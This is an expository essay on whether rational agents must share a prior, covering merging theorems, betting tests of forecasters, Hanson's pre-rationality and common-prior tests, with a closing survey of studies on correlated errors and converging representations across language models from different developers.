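A guarantee of agreement in the limit is compatible with any amount of disagreement before any given date. Because the merging theorem gives no rate, Lena and a colleague could be certain that they will eventually agree and still disagree for a million years.

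Vovk's betting approach gives numbers at every finite stage and doesn't require anyone to have a prior over whole sequences. Two gamblers start with $1 each, and each bets against one of the two forecasters at that forecaster's odds, never risking more than he has.

Suppose the first forecaster gives heads 50% and the second gives it 60%. Vovk's strategy has each gambler lean toward the other forecaster's opinion. If the coin lands heads, the first gambler's money grows by 10.1% and the second's shrinks by 8.2%. If it lands tails, the first gambler loses 10.1% and the second gains 12.4%. Either way, the product of their fortunes grows by about 1.02%. In general, if the forecasters give heads the probabilities p and q, each round multiplies the product by

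1 ÷ (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))².

This equals 1 when the forecasts are the same and is larger than 1 whenever they differ. Once the product reaches 10,000, at least one gambler has $100 or more.

| The two forecasts for heads | Rounds until one gambler has at least $100 |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 53 |
| 50% and 60% | about 910 |
| 50% and 51% | about 92,000 |

If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, the gambler betting against them has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. But if two forecasters stay ten points apart for 910 rounds, the gambler betting against at least one of them will have done so, whatever the sequence of tosses.

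The result covers only forecasts of the next observation. It also limits the total amount of disagreement but not when it occurs, so most of it may still come after a century of agreement. And failing the test doesn't force a forecaster to change, so Carol will keep saying 50% while she loses money to the gambler.

### Experts who bluff

Forecasters who may be bluffing are harder to test, and giving up countable additivity has another drawback here. Pomatto and colleagues imagine a tester checking whether a self-proclaimed expert knows anything. The tester first announces, for each opinion the expert might state, which finite records would discredit it. To be fair, the test must be one that every honest expert expects to pass with high probability, say 99%. A bluffer who knows nothing may choose an opinion at random.

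If experts can state any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, no fair test can reliably screen out a bluffer. For each test, a bluffer can choose an opinion at random in a way that gives almost a 99% chance of passing, however the data turn out. The proof treats the test as a game between the expert and nature. An expert who knew the probabilities nature had chosen could pass by reporting them. A minimax theorem then implies that a single random mixture of opinions works whatever nature chooses.

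The outcome changes if experts may state only opinions with the *merging property*, meaning they would merge with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to them. Then there is a fair test that no bluffer can be sure of passing. For instance, in a test based on runs of heads, an expert who says the coin is fair fails if the first 7 tosses are all heads, which has a probability of 1/128 for a fair coin. An expert who says heads has a 90% chance fails if the first 44 tosses are all heads. A bluffer who picks between these two opinions at random is certain to fail if the first 44 tosses are all heads, and a bluffer with a longer list of opinions is certain to fail after a long enough run.

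The lottery shows why the test needs the merging property. Suppose an expert says that the first tail will come on a toss chosen by a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. This opinion gives every finite run of heads a probability of 1 and "heads forever" a probability of 0, so no run of heads could count against it. If an opinion has the merging property, the probabilities it gives to finite records can approximate the probability of any event as closely as you like. That is why such opinions can merge, and why data can expose people who only pretend to hold them.

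The connection matters only when experts may be dishonest, because if they state their opinions honestly, a tester can always reject an opinion when an event it considered unlikely happens. The test is also weak, since 44 heads in a row may never turn up. For countably additive opinions, earlier researchers had found tests that a bluffer fails on all but a meager set of sequences. Pomatto and colleagues prove that no test this strong exists for the whole class of opinions with the merging property.

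### A guarantee from outside, or an expectation from within?

Another convergence theorem is unlikely to end this dispute, because the two sides want different things from objectivity. Suppose objectivity requires a guarantee that holds whatever anyone's prior is. We can come close for a coin with a fixed bias, provided everyone accepts that the bias is fixed and the tosses are independent. But Belot's own results imply that no method has such a guarantee for open-ended questions like Lena's, so this standard would count against every form of inquiry, not only Bayesian inquiry. Some Bayesians are happy to do without objectivity. Nielsen quotes the statistician Joseph Kadane, who calls claims of objectivity "insupportable".

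Suppose instead that objectivity requires only that each side expect the evidence to bring them together. Savage's defense then works wherever absolute continuity holds in both directions. Cisewski and colleagues' own standard of modesty is similar, since it requires rival scientific opinions to respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes. This is enough for the two doctors. If both expect a trial to end their argument, both have a reason to help pay for it, and an outside guarantee would hardly change what they do.

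For a patient who shares neither doctor's prior, however, the doctors' certainty that they will eventually agree is no reason to believe either of them. Two astrologers could be just as certain that another ten years of horoscopes will bring them into agreement. The patient would do better to ask for the doctors' past forecasts and check how a gambler would have done by betting against them.

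## Must rational agents share a prior?

The two doctors who disagree about the vitamin pill started with different priors. If one doctor's prior was a mistake, that doctor should correct it now, and the two may agree without a trial. If both priors were reasonable, Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to the doctors, and only evidence can bring them to agreement. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether rational people can have different priors.

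### The Harsanyi doctrine

The economist John Harsanyi brought common priors into game theory in 1967 to analyze games whose players don't know each other's aims or resources. With a common prior, he could treat such a game as one that starts with a random draw of the players' circumstances from known probabilities, with each player seeing only part of the result.

The common prior assumption was convenient, but Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Harsanyi also meant it as a claim about rationality. Harsanyi thought perfectly rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, because nothing else could make them differ. Economists call this the *Harsanyi doctrine*. Lederman quotes Aumann's version: "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only".

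Juries show the appeal of requiring rational agents to share a prior. Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that it would be disturbing if jurors who had heard the same evidence reached different conclusions because of personal traits unrelated to the crime.

Harsanyi hoped that rules such as simplicity and indifference would pick out the correct prior. The indifference rule gives equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart, but the result depends on how we list them. After ten heads in a row, someone who treats all sequences of coin tosses as equally likely will still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, while someone who treats all biases of the coin as equally likely will give it 92%. Simplicity has a similar problem, because what counts as simple depends on the reference machine. A defender can answer that rational people might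 have to share a prior even if nobody can write it down, but then the two doctors can't use the doctrine to find out which of them is wrong.

### What made the priors differ?

Aaronson asks people who think rational agents can have different priors what caused the difference. Suppose the doctors say that they had different teachers. Before they met those teachers, they presumably had the same prior, so their present opinions are posteriors reached through different experiences. If they name an earlier influence, the same argument applies to the time before it.

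Cowen and Hanson extend a similar argument to a person's ancestors. Most people think that someone's earlier and later opinions should come from one prior. If the reason is that the earlier self directly causes the later one, then parents and children should also share a prior. All humans have common ancestors, so all humans should then share a prior.

Most people would rather say that humans may already have different priors at conception. Cowen and Hanson reply that DNA has too few bits to encode separate opinions on everything adults can disagree about. It could encode a few general tendencies, such as optimism or a belief that one reasons better than other people.

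These arguments have two gaps. First, a teacher can change a student's mind without evidence, for instance by making an idea fashionable, in which case the student's later opinions are not updates of the earlier ones. Second, an embryo has no opinions, so tracing two people's opinions back far enough leads to two beings with no prior rather than a shared one. But it is still fair to ask anyone who relies on a prior where it came from, and whether that process had any connection to the truth.

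### When a gene decides the prior

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this question into a formal condition. Suppose Rosa and her brother Sam have seen the same accounts for the family restaurant. Rosa gives it an 80% chance of surviving the next five years, and Sam gives it 40%. Both think a gene explains the difference. Each sibling had an independent 50% chance of inheriting optimism, which produces a prior of 80%, and otherwise inherited pessimism, which produces a prior of 40%.

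The construction has four steps:

1. Start with an ordinary model, which has two states here: the restaurant survives or it closes. Such models assume that everyone knows everyone's prior, so Rosa has no way to express the thought that she might have had a different one.
2. Enlarge the states, so that each one specifies the restaurant's future and also which prior each sibling received. There are now 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.
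3. Give each sibling a *pre-prior*, which is a probability distribution over these eight states. It represents what that sibling would think about the restaurant and the genes without knowing who had inherited what. Rosa's pre-prior may differ from Sam's.
4. Require each sibling's prior to follow from the pre-prior by updating on the inheritance. Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*:

pre-prior probability of an event, given the priors everyone received = own prior probability of the event.

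The condition applies to every inheritance that Rosa thinks possible. Her pre-prior must therefore assign survival a probability of 80% if she inherited optimism and 40% if she inherited pessimism. Given her own gene, Sam's gene must not change that probability.

Rosa can't meet this condition if she accepts ordinary genetics. If her gene has nothing to do with the restaurant's future, her pre-prior gives survival the same probability whichever gene she has, and one number can't be both 80% and 40%. To satisfy the condition with these two priors, she would have to believe the following:

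| | If the restaurant will survive | If it will close |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Rosa inherited optimism | 67% | 25% |
| Chance that Sam inherited optimism | 50% | 50% |

So Rosa would have to think that her genes predicted the fate of a restaurant decades in advance and that her brother's didn't. Sam would have to think the opposite. If they accept ordinary genetics instead, pre-rationality requires them not to let the gene affect their opinions. If Rosa's pre-prior gives the restaurant a 60% chance of surviving, her prior should also be 60%, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist.

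More generally, suppose Rosa thinks that she could just as easily have had Sam's prior and he hers, whether or not the restaurant survives. Hanson proves that the two priors must then give survival the same probability. Similarly, two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite can both be pre-rational only if each thinks that his own prior came from a process that tracks the size of the universe better than the other's did.

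Hanson argues that upbringing does little to justify different priors, because standard theories of culture give little reason to think that some children are better than others at copying the adults who are right. A tendency that all humans share might be compatible with pre-rationality, but it couldn't explain why two humans differ.

### Can people call their own prior the lucky one?

Pre-rationality is demanding because it requires every prior that Rosa might have had to be right for the circumstances in which she would have had it. A participant in the online discussion *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* objects that someone born in the Dark Ages would have had many worse beliefs and would have been mistaken. Rosa can similarly say that the restaurant's chance is 80% whichever gene she has, and that she would have been wrong if she had been a pessimist. Her pre-prior then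 matches the prior she actually has, and she can accept ordinary genetics. She violates Hanson's condition only for a gene she didn't inherit.

Hanson agrees in that discussion that people who think this way are not pre-rational by his definition. He says his main purpose was to show that people can't agree to disagree if they have a common belief that none of them is crazy.

Sam can defend his 40% the same way, so each sibling would be claiming, without evidence, to be the one with the lucky gene. Cowen and Hanson observe that people dislike such claims when others make them. We criticize a school administrator who favors his own son for an award, even if he sincerely thinks the boy deserves it. Yet in one survey they cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten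 leaders in their field. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people break standards of rationality they apply to others. That inconsistency wouldn't prove that the standards are correct.

Hanson's argument works best when both people admit that something arbitrary caused their priors to differ. It has less force against the AI forecasters, who disagreed about whether to trust slow historical trends or multi-step theoretical arguments. Each side thinks its own way of forming opinions is more reliable, which is the sort of dispute about the origins of priors that Hanson's theorem allows. They can investigate that dispute by checking how well each method has predicted other things.

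### Are probabilities as personal as tastes?

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their prior probabilities. Savage's theory derives both for each person individually. Nobody thinks rationality requires two people to enjoy the same food, so economists need a reason to think it requires them to have the same prior.

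According to Hédoin, Morris found that most of the reasons economists give for assuming a common prior are practical. They worry, for example, that without this assumption they could explain any behavior by choosing suitable priors. But they could do the same by choosing suitable utilities, and they don't conclude that everyone has the same tastes.

Choices alone can't distinguish a difference in priors from a difference in tastes. Suppose someone has Bob's opinion of the dam but values a dollar 81 times as much if it fails as if it doesn't. They will make exactly the same choices as someone who has Alice's opinion and values a dollar equally either way. So one could insist that everyone has the same prior and only tastes differ. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* replies that one could just as well insist on the reverse, and that people usually mean different things by probability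 and utility. In practice, a track record can also give someone a reason to change their opinions but not their tastes. If Rosa gives each of a hundred restaurants an 80% chance of surviving and only 40 do, she has a reason to change her opinions, but no such record could show that she is wrong to like olives.

Permissivists think that one body of evidence can support several different opinions. Their opponents accept the *Uniqueness Thesis*. As Lederman states it, if someone is fully rational in holding an opinion, anyone with the same total evidence and a different opinion is not fully rational.

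Permissivists need some limits. As Cowen and Hanson note, evidence seldom settles a question completely, so if every prior were rational, almost every belief would be too. A person could even switch priors every minute without anyone being able to object. Lederman describes a moderate view on which people in a particular group, such as scientists with similar training, share a prior about their own field but not about everything.

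Hédoin argues that the Uniqueness Thesis is especially doubtful for social events. Whether a bank fails next week depends partly on whether its depositors expect it to fail. Even if there were a correct rule for choosing priors, a depositor would have reason to use it only if the others were likely to use it too. On this view, a common prior might come from a shared culture, but rationality alone wouldn't supply one. A defender of uniqueness can answer that the correct rule would take account of any evidence about the other depositors. The argument also doesn't cover questions such as the size of the universe, which doesn't depend on what anyone expects.

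### A prior that nobody ever had

Poker players can have a common prior in a straightforward sense, because there is a time before the deal when none of them has seen any cards. Two adults from different countries have never been in that position for most of what they know. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul argued that the common prior assumption is problematic whether or not such a stage existed.

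If there was an earlier time when people actually held their priors, nothing in Savage's theory requires those beliefs to have been the same, or requires each person to have known the other's. If there was no such time, the only real beliefs are the present ones, about the world, about the other person's opinions, and so on. The priors are then "artifacts of a notational device", a phrase Hédoin quotes from Gul, and it is unclear what it means to say that they are equal.

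Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. Axiomatic theories often rely on situations that never occurred, and Savage's theory is based on how people would choose among bets that nobody will offer them. Aumann proved that people have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and would always give the same probabilities when they had the same information.

Hédoin rightly objects that the last condition restates the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann explains in his reply what the doctrine could mean without an earlier stage, but he gives no reason to believe it. He also said that there was no evidence that people could knowingly have different priors, and Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample. This is a weak counterexample, because bettors may also have different information or simply enjoy betting.

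### Using bets to test for a common prior

Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answer Gul differently in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, by describing a common prior in terms of present beliefs alone. The best-known result of this kind uses bets.

Someone's present beliefs are usually compatible with many priors. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observes that these are exactly the weighted averages of the posteriors that the person might have in different states. A common prior exists if at least one distribution is compatible with everyone's beliefs. Morris, Samet and Yossi Feinberg, among others, proved that bets can reveal whether there is one:

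*A common prior exists if and only if there is no bet from which everyone expects to gain in every state.*

If two people share a prior, there is no bet that both will want, by the same averaging that proves Aumann's theorem. If they don't share one, such a bet exists. The priors compatible with each person's beliefs form a solid shape with no dents, and if the two shapes don't touch, a flat surface can separate them. The position of that surface gives the payoffs of the bet.

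For Rosa and Sam, there are two states. At first neither knows anything more about the restaurant, so Rosa's beliefs are compatible only with a prior of 80% and Sam's only with a prior of 40%. They have no common prior, so there must be a bet that both want. Suppose Sam will pay Rosa $4 if the restaurant survives, and Rosa will pay Sam $6 if it closes. Their expected profits are

Rosa: 0.8 × $4 − 0.2 × $6 = $2
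Sam: 0.6 × $6 − 0.4 × $4 = $2.

Now suppose Rosa reads a letter from the landlord that tells her for certain whether the restaurant will survive. Sam knows she has read it but not what it says. Her posterior is now either 100% or 0%, which is compatible with any prior between 0% and 100%, including Sam's 40%. A common prior therefore exists, and no bet appeals to both siblings in both states, because any bet that Sam likes must cost Rosa money in at least one state, and in that state she would know it.

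Rosa and Sam pass the test even though she started at 80% and he at 40%. The test therefore gives a common prior a clear meaning, but a weaker one than Harsanyi had in mind. It shows whether people's beliefs look as if they came from one prior, not whether they would agree given the same information.

The test can also miss a disagreement. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* describes four states grouped into two pairs. Two people always know which pair contains the true state. They agree on the probabilities within the first pair, but in the second, one person gives the two states equal probabilities and the other gives them 1/4 and 3/4. A common prior still exists, but only because it can give the second pair zero probability. We have to test each pair separately to detect the disagreement.

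### Almost common priors

Even a slight mismatch between people's beliefs can rule out a common prior. Hellman cites his result with Samet that "typical" posteriors, in the topological sense that Belot uses, have no common prior. He also shows that it is an exaggeration to say, as defenders of the Harsanyi doctrine sometimes do, that anything is possible without common priors.

He defines the *prior distance* between two people as the smallest total variation distance between a prior compatible with one person's beliefs and a prior compatible with the other's. If this distance is ε, and the states don't divide into separate groups as in the last example, then:

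- If the two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most ε.
- It can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain more than ε/2 times the difference between a bet's highest and lowest payoffs.

When ε is zero, the first result is Aumann's theorem. Before the letter arrives, Rosa and Sam are 0.4 apart. Their bet pays Rosa from −$6 to +$4, a range of $10, so the limit on their expected gains is $2 each, which is what they expect. A broker's fee of more than $2 each would stop the bet. If they were only 0.01 apart, a fee of more than five cents each would be enough.

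Hellman also shows that the distance tends to shrink as people get more information. For Rosa and Sam, it drops to zero once she reads the letter. From their actual starting opinions, we might think they could openly disagree by up to 40 points, but we can tell from their present beliefs that they can't openly disagree at all.

### Beliefs that match in pairs but fit no common prior

With three or more people, checking whether each pair could share a prior may not show whether the whole group could. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) describes three analysts trying to identify a piece of metal. One has concluded that it is gray, another that it tarnishes and the third that it is precious. Each assigns probabilities to the metals that fit their own conclusion.

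| | Platinum | Iron | Bismuth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is gray" | 20% | 30% | 0 | Aluminum 50% |
| "It tarnishes" | 0 | 20% | 30% | Copper 50% |
| "It is precious" | 30% | 0 | 20% | Gold 50% |

Any two analysts have just one metal in common, so they would agree on that metal if they pooled their evidence. But no common prior could have produced all three sets of beliefs, because it would have to make platinum more probable than bismuth, bismuth more probable than iron, and iron more probable than platinum.

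Biesel and colleagues use a diagram of the group to work out when this can happen. Each person is a dot, and a line joins any two people who both give positive probability to the same event. If three people give positive probability to the same event, their triangle is filled in. Matching in pairs guarantees a common prior exactly when the diagram has no hole that a loop could go around. The three analysts form an empty triangle, so they have no such guarantee.

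A fourth analyst could consider platinum, iron and bismuth all possible, but couldn't match the relative probabilities that the other three assign. That would require iron to be 1.5 times as probable as platinum, bismuth 1.5 times as probable as iron, and platinum 1.5 times as probable as bismuth. Platinum would then have to be more than three times as probable as itself.

This problem doesn't arise among people whose evidence is all true. No metal is on all three analysts' lists, so at least one analyst has ruled out the right answer. If everyone in a group gives the truth a positive probability, matching in pairs is enough to avoid the problem. The result matters more for groups in which someone has made a mistake or overlooked a possibility.

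### No trade without a common prior

Investors trade far more than private information alone could explain if they had a common prior. Some economists take this as evidence that their priors differ. But *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) shows that investors who don't trade with each other need not have similar priors.

Suppose several people can trade shares in an oil well worth nothing, $5 million or $10 million. One of them is a geologist who can tell whether the well is dry. She values it at zero if it is and at $5 million or more if it isn't, so the others can't know her valuation without learning whether the well is dry. Until they do, it can't be common knowledge that her valuation differs from theirs, however different their priors are.

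Galanis proves that this kind of knowledge is necessary and sufficient to rule out open disagreement about a security's value when priors may differ. There must be a trader who would know that the value is below some threshold in one state that the group hasn't commonly ruled out, and above it in another such state. Open disagreement can still become possible later. If the geologist announces that the well isn't dry but can't tell whether it is worth $5 million or $10 million, the traders can openly disagree about which it is, and those with different priors may start to trade.

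## Are AI systems from different developers alike in what they believe?

The origin of an AI system's prior is easier to trace than that of a person's, because developers choose the model's design, the text it learns from and the answers they later reward. Most current systems are large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing and then learn to answer questions. Researchers have put the same questions to models from many developers, so we can see how similar their answers are and try to work out why.

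### What plays the part of a prior?

A model's prior depends on which evidence we mean. If a user pastes a medical report into a chat and asks for a diagnosis, the prior is the probabilities the model would have given without the report, which already reflect what it learned in training. If the evidence is the training text itself, the prior must come from what was there before the model learned from any text: its architecture (the layout of its calculations), the training method and the random numbers from which training starts.

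Differences in architecture can keep AI systems from becoming alike, even when they see the same data. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a pile of granules. The models saw the same data through different ready-made vision systems. Those with vision systems based on transformers, the design behind most language models, came to group situations in similar ways. The model with an older, convolutional vision system still grouped them differently. But it also did worst on four of the five tasks, so it may simply have learned less.

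After the main training, developers fine-tune a model by training it on example answers and rewarding the kinds of answers they want. This can change a model's opinions a lot. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one item in each of 96 categories, such as trees and tools. Two of the models, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same base model and differ only in later training, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 categories.

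Developers train their models on much of the same web text. This gives the models shared evidence but not a common prior, just as reading the same dam reports didn't give Alice and Bob a common prior. Two models could also start with the same architecture and the same random initial weights, then learn from two libraries with no book in common. They would have something close to a common prior but no shared data.

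Fine-tuning makes a common prior less likely, because it can change beliefs without adding information. If a developer rewards a model for sounding confident, the probabilities it assigns may change even though it has learned nothing about the world. Even two models built from the same base may then have beliefs that fit no common prior.

### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so researchers look at the questions that both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for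 random choice.

Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. In the first set, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. In the study's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. The questions may explain part of this, because accurate models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option. Accurate models will also agree on a correct answer that a mistaken answer key marks as wrong.

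These models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are now several generations old. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana published a newer test in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked 15 openly available models from five families to judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from both the models' internal activity and their written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

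That difference has little effect on how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 6% of false claims. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to 11%, and a correlation of 0.36 raises it to 13%. With the correlation still at 0.36, cutting both error rates to 20% would lower the shared rate to 10%, so a modest gain in accuracy helps more than pairing models from different families. In the actual data, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026)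 similarly found that a second checker from another family was no more independent of the first model's verdicts than one from the same family.

Two models can make the same error without sharing a belief. Gorbett and colleagues also paired each false claim with its true opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". When two models both accepted a false claim in writing, they also both accepted its opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, even after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. In those cases, both models fail to distinguish the two claims, so it would be odd to say that they agree about which number is larger.

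### Forecasts that miss together

Forecasts are closer to the probabilities that the theorems describe. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some random variation.

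This conclusion is too strong because the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had formed their views independently.

We can work out what to expect from forecasters who know more than that. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, both forecasters are well calibrated (what they call 70% likely happens 70% of the time), and their evidence is entirely separate once the outcome is given. If they are equally accurate, their errors then correlate at

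average squared error ÷ 0.25.

The three models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, so the errors of equally accurate independent forecasters would correlate at roughly 0.7. This benchmark is rough because the models weren't perfectly calibrated, but it accounts for most of the reported correlation. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions, so it may not be comparable.

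All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence that they are alike, because a shared outcome term can't produce it.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four versions of Claude, up to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and two older Qwen models from Alibaba on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models saw only the question and couldn't search the web. Their squared errors correlated at 0.42 on average for questions resolved by the end of 2024, and at 0.62 for questions resolved after June 2025, which were mostly too recent for the models to have learned the answers. Most of the increase came from pairs of Claude models.

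So memorized answers don't make these forecasts alike. When the models can't remember what happened, they seem to give similar cautious guesses. Squared errors have the same flaw as Spiro's measure, since two forecasters who always gave the same cautious number would have perfectly correlated errors. The rise could therefore come from shared ignorance as well as shared opinions.

### Oak, hammer, serendipity

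Some researchers compare models using questions that have no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They report detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times. Software converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of responses, with 1 meaning identical. Responses from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

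Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the second comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They therefore scored pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the threshold of 0.8 that the first study had treated as a sign of convergence. In the first study, 61% of pairs passed, about two to three times the new baseline, so a real effect remains.

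The reassessment doesn't show that models are original. Of 750 new time metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether 80% is high. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of their paid participants had used a language model.

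Parikh's one-word answers avoid both problems, because the scoring needs only exact matches and older surveys recorded what people say. The 105 models are also much more recent, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered every question eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

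People's answers vary more than the models' do. In a survey of American students from around 2004, only 31% named an oak first when asked for trees. Across the 20 categories that the survey shared with the census, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and the models were more uniform in 18 of the 20. The tasks weren't identical, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

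"Carrot" made up 92% of the models' 828 answers for vegetables, while "potato", a more common word, appeared only 4 times, so the models aren't just repeating common words. Parikh also followed some openly published models through their training. One of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the 105 models' favorite answer 23% of the time before fine-tuning and 54% after training on example answers. Later rounds of fine-tuning changed little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions. Even before fine-tuning, it gave the favorite the highest probability among the leading answers in 68% of categories. This suggests that the preference came mostly from the text the model was first trained on, and that fine-tuning made the model give that answer more consistently.

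### Do models organize the world in the same way?

Two models might give different answers but still sort the world into the same categories. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They had found that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations resembled those of vision models.

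*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can raise the usual scores for similarity between models' internal representations. Larger models tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more alike by chance. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and with more pairs to compare, the best match is closer even in random data.

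To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions and shuffled which caption went with which image. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled data and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with language ability, before correction | After correction |
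|---|---|---|
| Overall arrangement of the points (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Which points are nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The second measure is how many of the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model have captions among the ten closest to that image's caption in the language model. Capable models increasingly match on this measure. Their overall arrangements of images and captions match much less, so Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis about local neighborhoods only.

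A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by You, Jang and colleagues, argues that the neighbor and overall measures differ in more than scope, because only the overall measure depends on exact distances. The researchers therefore built an overall measure that also ignores exact distances. They connected all the points with the shortest possible network of links and checked which links two models had in common. More capable models agreed more on these links, even after the correction for size. When the links also had to match in length, agreement weakened both locally and overall. Models thus increasingly agree about which things belong together, but much less about how far apart they are.

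This fits the theory of natural latents, which gives conditions for agents with the same predictions to share concepts. But agents that share concepts can still have different opinions. Two doctors can agree that measles is more like rubella than like a broken leg and still disagree about what a patient has. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 open models on 800 reasoning problems and found a similar split. The similarity between models was 0.88 in the layers that take in a problem, but only 0.27 in the later layers that lead to an answer. Except in mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong.

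Those scores lack Gröger and colleagues' correction, which matters because in one of the study's own checks, untrained models with random weights scored 0.86, higher than the 0.61 for trained models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses a different measure and reports almost no similarity between untrained models. How similar untrained models appear thus depends on the measure, so it is risky to infer a common prior from any one measure.

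### One world or one internet?

Models might resemble each other because they have all learned about the same world. They might also have copied the same internet text, and one another, since the web now contains a lot of model-written text.

Shared mistakes are evidence of copying. A teacher suspects copying when two exam papers have the same strange mistake, but not when they have the same right answer. Learning about the same world would explain why models agree when they are right. It doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, or why so many of them produce the word "serendipity".

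In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from four developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on the same 172 of the 3,000 questions. If four models each made independent errors 20% of the time, they would all be wrong on about five. Fukui also compared which of the ten questions each model got wrong unusually often, found correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the models, and attributes this to the text they all learned from.

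About 44% of the shared errors concern one question, whether people used the script for religion. The models answered yes too often. That may partly reflect a looser reading of the question, since many scripts have been used to write a prayer at some point. Without that question, 97 shared errors remain, still far more than chance would produce if every question were equally hard.

There are also a few hints of copying between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Jiang and colleagues list training on text generated by other models as a possible cause of the similarity they found, but they couldn't check, because developers keep their training data secret.

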